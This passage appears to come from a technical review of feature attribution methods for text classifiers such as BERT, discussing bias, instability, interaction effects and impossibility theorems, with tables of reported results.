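Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared whole phrases, counting a phrase as chosen if a method picked any of its tokens. They used agreement@k, which is 0.5 when two lists have nothing in common, and let the number of chosen tokens vary with the text. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. But two methods are also more likely to choose the same phrase by chance than the same token. When they compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between methods was about 0.03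 above chance in both cases, so comparing phrases removes little of the real disagreement. LIME and SHAP agreed more than average, at 0.78 for tokens and 0.82 for phrases.

A classifier may rely on certain words or positions because they help predict the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to rule this out by training classifiers on meaningless texts with random labels. In one of their three datasets, each text is a random string of 20 full stops and commas. They trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, and the classifiers performed at chance, as expected with random labels.

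On the strings of full stops and commas, an unbiased method's top token would fall equally often on each of the 20 positions, and would be a full stop as often as a comma. The table shows how far each method departed from this, measured by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
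|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A distance of 0.53 is roughly what we would see if one position came first in 60% of the texts and the others shared the rest equally. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT showed less position preference than BERT on two datasets and tied with it on the third, while BERT showed less word preference on all three. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but two models are too few to show that one exists.

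They attribute the preferences largely to the methods, because the labels gave the classifiers no reason to favour any position. This doesn't quite follow, since a classifier that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and that function may really be more sensitive to the first token. The effects were also tiny. On another of the artificial datasets, their two masking measures for the top token averaged at most 0.07 in size. The results are therefore a warning mainly about texts without clear evidence, where a slight positional preference can decide which token ranks first.

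They also ran a test with real evidence, asking classifiers to detect statements about cause and effect. Each positive text joined three causal sentences, and the test included all six orders of them. If one sentence has the strongest cue, a method that follows the cue should find it in each position a third of the time. The classifiers' F1 exceeded 0.98. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without any causal statement. ModernBERT's explanations were less skewed overall, though on its positive texts the distance from an even split was 0.11 for SHAP and only 0.01 for LIME.

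### The same predictions, different rankings

Retraining a classifier can change the ranking even when the method and the predicted label stay the same, as Bogaert and colleagues found with LRP. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data from the same pretrained encoder, varying only the random starting values of the layers on top. They compared each pair only on the test texts where both classifiers agreed, which were the vast majority. *More Than Words*, a follow-up by Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), took this instability as its starting point.

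The table gives the overlap between the top 25% of tokens for the two classifiers, measured as intersection over union and averaged over four models and four datasets. In the last column, the second classifier is a copy of the first with random weights in its top layers.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
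| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.56 means the two lists share about 72% of their tokens. The overlap for integrated gradients ranged from 0.35 for RoBERTa on financial headlines to 0.82 for DistilBERT on IMDB.

Two classifiers that give the same labels can still differ in their probabilities and in how they react to edited texts, so implementation invariance doesn't require identical scores for them. Zafar and colleagues call their paired classifiers functionally equivalent and treat the difference in rankings as a failure of the methods. But the classifiers may rely on different words because, as Zafar and colleagues themselves suggest, a review often contains several words of praise and any one of them may be enough for a positive label.

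*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a general proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together. The proof starts from the Rashomon property, the existence of different models that perform equally well. If "superb" and "brilliant" nearly always occur together in the training reviews, one classifier can learn to rely on the first and another on the second. Faithful rankings then have to differ between the two classifiers.

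Stability alone is therefore a poor measure of quality, since a method that ranked words by length would be perfectly stable. The plain gradient had the highest overlap between trained classifiers, but the overlap was just as high when the top layers were random. Some overlap is expected in that case because the encoder kept its weights, but SHAP's overlap was much lower, so it need not be so large. Ferrando and colleagues found that ALTI's scores were more consistent than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models with different random starts. ALTI ignores the feed-forward networks and the classification head, so part of its consistency may come from leaving out parts where the models differ.

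### Which method is wrong?

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate the same Shapley values. Their τ on SST-2 is 0.04, so at least one of them must approximate those values badly. Most pairs of methods, however, estimate different quantities. In the "not good" example, DecompX gave "not" a score of 0 because it holds the attention weights fixed, while integrated gradients gave it −1.21, and both calculations were correct. Changing the baseline can also change the scores without introducing an error. A user therefore has to check that two methods estimate the same quantity before treating their disagreement as evidence against either one.

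Kamp and colleagues suggest that the majority of methods is more likely to be faithful, just as a scientific finding is more credible when different experiments confirm it. In the tests with random labels, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six comparisons for position and four of six for words. However, the measure nearly guarantees this result if most methods are close to an even distribution, because the method farthest from them will usually also be far from even. If most methods shared a bias, an unbiased method would be the outlier. Related methods, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, also tend to agree with each other.

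Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, because a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. They recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match their intuition. That would favour plausible explanations, which carries the risks Jacovi and Goldberg described. Finding out what a ranking has to leave out is more useful.

### When either word is enough

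Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or "brilliant", and 0 otherwise. For "A superb film, brilliant throughout.", deleting either word changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the output by 1. If each word's score is to equal the effect of deleting it, and the two scores are to add up to the effect of deleting both, we need

a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1

No pair of numbers satisfies all three equations. The problem comes from the classifier and the format of the scores, so a better attribution method can't solve it.

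Suppose another classifier outputs 1 if a review contains both "five" and "stars", and 0 otherwise. In "Five stars.", deleting either word or both lowers the output by 1. The equations become a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1, which also have no solution.

To apply integrated gradients, we write the first classifier as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and the second as x₁x₂, where each variable is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ for the first classifier and x₂ for the second. Both slopes average ½ along the straight path from a zero baseline to the input.

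| | "superb" OR "brilliant" | "five" AND "stars" |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion scores | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley scores | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Integrated gradients gives both reviews the same scores, although deleting one word does nothing in the first and removes all the evidence in the second. Occlusion separates the two cases, but its scores for the first review suggest that neither word matters. The last row contains what the pairs of scores leave out:

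interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

It is 0 if the effects of the two words add up, negative if the words are redundant, and positive if the words have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

The same limit affects masking tests. Edin and colleagues compare two models of four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

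By trying every masking order, they found that the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.6 for f₃ and 0.925 for f₄. The best possible sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.325 for f₃ and 0.65 for f₄. No single ranking is best on both measures. For f₃, the highest comprehensiveness requires masking x₁ and x₂ first. Sufficiency is measured by masking inputs in the reverse order, so such a ranking masks x₃ and x₄ first and gets 0.4. Reaching 0.325 requires first masking one input from each pair, which leaves the output unchanged for two steps.

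### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that are linear and complete relative to one or more baselines. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

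The questions concern how the output behaves when one feature changes within some distance of its actual value. A user may want to know whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output depends on it at all. For any two possible behaviours, the user sees the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user decides correctly, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

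specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with a probability of ½ for each, already reaches this limit.

The proof uses a model whose output depends on only one feature. Linearity and completeness then fix that feature's score at F(x) − F(x′), however F varies between the baseline x′ and the input x. Two models illustrate this with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is F(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1 to reach 1 at x = 1. Every complete and linear method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but a small increase in x above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any desired score, a model exists that has both.

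The theorem as stated doesn't cover DecompX, whose shares add up to the logit itself. But its AbsDot version fails on the same example. It assigns the whole output to the only input, so the score is again 1 in both models.

The construction depends on changing the model's behaviour away from the input. This requires part of the baseline to lie outside the region the user is asking about, and the possible models to include functions that bend where required. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and most methods identify a linear model's behaviour correctly. The result is also about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the scores mislead for a particular trained classifier, because training may rarely produce models like the second one above.

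Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. A calculation for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a random a, gave a similar result. With a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at the input for between a quarter and half of these models.

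For small enough changes, the gradient gives the correct answer. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model on changed inputs. This always works, but it can take many runs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant dependence more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

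Questions about text often take less computation to answer. To check whether the classification depends on "superb", a user can delete the word and run the classifier once. The two classifiers in the last example respond differently to small changes in the input, but in both, the feature adds exactly 1 to the output relative to the baseline, which matches its score. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use integrated gradients to predict the effect of an edit, but a much weaker reason not to use it to divide up a difference in output.

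### Scoring pairs, phrases and sentences

Adding interaction scores distinguishes OR from AND, but the number of scores grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of seven tokens has 21 pairs, and one of 100 tokens has 4,950. Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among three or more words. If any one of the three adjectives in "A superb, brilliant, wonderful film" is enough for the classifier to output 1, deleting any two of them leaves the output at 1. The interaction of "superb" and "brilliant" in the full review is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. A complete account needs the output for every subset of the words, which means 32 runs for five words and about a million for 20.

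Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of phrases. They used BERT and the encoder-decoder model BART on entailment (SNLI) and checking a claim against evidence (FEVER), both of which involve comparing two texts. Every pair takes one part from each text. For the texts "A man sleeps on a bench" and "A man is running", a token pair could be "sleeps" and "running", and a phrase pair could be "sleeps on a bench" and "is running". Redundant words within a single review would therefore not form a pair.

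For each format, the study used versions of Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. It grouped token pairs into phrase pairs with an algorithm that finds clusters in networks, then gave each phrase pair the average score of its token pairs. To keep the comparison fair, it selected the same number of distinct tokens in every format.

No format scored best on every test. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness, meaning that masking them changed the prediction most often, while phrase pairs had the best sufficiency. Both kinds of pairs matched human annotations better than single tokens did, and phrase pairs matched people's own pairings best. Phrase pairs also most helped a second model learn to predict the classifier's answers, a test that stands in for people trying to understand the classifier.

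Sun and colleagues measured readability by entropy, which is low when a few items have most of the total score. Four scores in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, compared with 1.39 for four equal scores. By this measure, single tokens and phrase pairs were easier to understand than token pairs. But entropy understates the effort that phrase pairs require, because each pair counts as one item even if a reader has to take in a dozen words and work out how the two phrases are related.

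Scoring whole sentences is simpler. With integrated gradients, a sentence's score is the sum of its token scores. This solves the OR problem if the redundant words are in the same sentence, because "superb" and "brilliant" together get ½ + ½ = 1, which is the effect of deleting the sentence. The problem remains if they are in different sentences.

Zafar and colleagues found in *More Than Words* that sentence rankings were often more stable than token rankings. With SHAP on IMDB reviews, two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random initialization had the same top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases, and never the same top 25% of tokens. But small sets are more likely to match by chance. With eight sentences, two random choices of the top two agree once in 28 times, while an exact match of 40 tokens is practically impossible. The median overlap was higher for sentences in eight of twelve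 combinations of model and dataset, but on Wikipedia articles, tokens were more stable for all four models.

They also asked online workers to judge the sentiment of IMDB reviews or to decide whether a Wikipedia article had a promotional tone. The workers saw the texts either with about 10% of each highlighted or with no highlights.

| Highlights | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
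| None | 87% | 62% |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

Highlighted sentences did better than highlighted tokens on both tasks. Zafar and colleagues call them significantly better, but in their own tests neither difference in accuracy was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On IMDB, workers were most accurate without highlights. Film reviews are easy to judge, so highlights may mostly distract from the text. Whole sentences may have helped a little on the harder Wikipedia task.
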